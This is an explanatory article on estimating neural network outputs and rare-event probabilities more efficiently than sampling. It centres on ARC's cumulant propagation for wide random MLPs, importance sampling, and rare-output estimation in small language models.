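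The gain could be far greater for rare events, which are the main interest of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take only about 3 million runs. But this works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10^12.

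### Networks with random weights

The most detailed comparison is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. The number of sums is the layer's width. Wu and colleagues chose the weights at random and estimated the average of each output over independent standard normal inputs.

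Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. In its second-order form it works as follows:

1. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. For each layer, it calculates the means and covariances of the weighted sums.
3. It treats the sums as normally distributed, and works out approximately how replacing negative values with zero changes their means and covariances.
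4. It repeats this for every layer and returns the means of the outputs.

A version of order K also tracks relationships among up to K neurons at a time and treats most higher-order ones as zero. This works well in wide networks because a sum of many small random contributions is close to normally distributed. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error falls roughly as 1/w^K, where w is the width.

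Wu and colleagues prove that for small enough errors, their fastest version needs about w times less computation than sampling. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth whose layers apply a polynomial to each sum. Replacing negative sums with zero is not a polynomial operation, so for those networks the evidence comes from experiments. They tested widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with five random networks of each kind. At width 256, their faster versions compared with sampling as follows:

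| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Lower at first, but higher once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, one run of the network takes about 655,000 arithmetic operations. By the paper's operation counts, the second-order method uses about as much computation as 730 runs, the third-order method 16,000, and the fourth-order method 3 million. With 16,000 runs, sampling has a squared error of 1/16,000 of the variance of a single output, and the third-order method's squared error was at least ten times smaller.

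Random sampling is still more accurate for the same amount of computation in deep or narrow networks. Its error doesn't grow with depth, whereas Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their Kth-order method grows as the number of layers to the power K. If so, going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies the fourth-order method's error by 256. In narrow networks, tracking more relationships can even make the estimate worse.

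Sampling also does better when the budget is measured in running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its new method is often slower than sampling for the same accuracy, although it remains ahead with two hidden layers. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time. A comparison at equal cost therefore has to specify whether it counts operations or running time.

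The Alignment Research Center has tried similar methods on other random problems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that its method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how many truth assignments satisfy a random set of three-part clauses. Its method for the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers, is further behind.

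In 2026 ARC also started a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), which describes one entry, takes a weighted average of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. The entrant reports a 24.85% improvement over its baseline on 100 networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. Such averages require the computation for both methods, but they can help when the methods' errors are unrelated. If sampling's squared error is three times the other method's, the average's squared error is 0.75² + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75 of the other method's, a reduction of 25%.

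### Rare outputs and trained networks

Wu and colleagues also estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold. They tested networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities near 1/570,000, their third-order method had a relative error below 30%. The standard error formula implies that sampling would need more than 6 million runs to be as accurate. With only 5,695 runs, sampling is less accurate than always answering zero.

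But plain sampling is a weak baseline for rare events. Wu and colleagues also used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third-order statistic of the number that had to exceed the threshold, then calculated the probability from those. This did much better than counting how often the event occurred, but not as well as their own method.

Another improvement is importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate. For example, twenty fair coins all land heads with a probability of about one in a million. If the simulated coins instead land heads 90% of the time, all twenty do so in about 12% of trials. Multiplying the observed fraction by (0.5/0.9)^20 gives an estimate of the original probability. About 720 trials then give an error of 10%, whereas fair coins would need about 10^8 trials.

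Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two importance-sampling methods with two more analytical ones in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The analytical methods fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it to the rare output. The models were small, with one to four layers according to Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025). On two of them, the importance-sampling methods had error scores between 2.2 and 3.3, averaged over eight kinds of text, while the extrapolation methods scored between 3.8 and 6.1.

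ARC has since worked mainly on networks with random weights, as a first step towards trained ones. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and cumulant propagation would miss them without advice about which ones to track. ARC has not yet worked out how to produce that advice. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples.

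Meanwhile, research on trained language models has continued to improve sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adaptively searches a model's internal states for those that lead to the rare output. It points out that finding one failure is different from estimating how often failures occur, and that ARC's guarantees cover only random networks whose inputs follow a known formula.

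### Questions with nothing to sample

Unlike optimality, the sampling benchmark doesn't require a proof that no better estimator exists, and it can be applied with actual computing limits on an actual machine. But an estimator can match sampling and still be far from the best available. For example, an estimate of the fraction of seven-digit numbers that are prime would match sampling if it were accurate to within half a percentage point and took as much computation as 2,400 primality tests. The calculus estimate would still be about 200 times more accurate and take much less work.

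The benchmark is also of little use for a single question. A pedestrian could sample numbers that pass the three quick checks to estimate what fraction are prime, but each trial would require testing a number as large as the one on the licence plate, and testing the plate's own number once would settle the bet. For Goldbach's conjecture, one could check random even numbers and find that each is the sum of two primes. This is evidence that exceptions are rare, but a single exception would refute the conjecture, and sampling gives no probability that one exists.

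Even when sampling is possible, checking an estimate can take far more computation than making it. To measure the errors in their experiments, Wu and colleagues approximated the true averages with 2^34 runs, or about 17 billion. Nobody could check an estimate of 10^−18 that way, so trust in it would have to come from the method's accuracy on similar problems with more common events.
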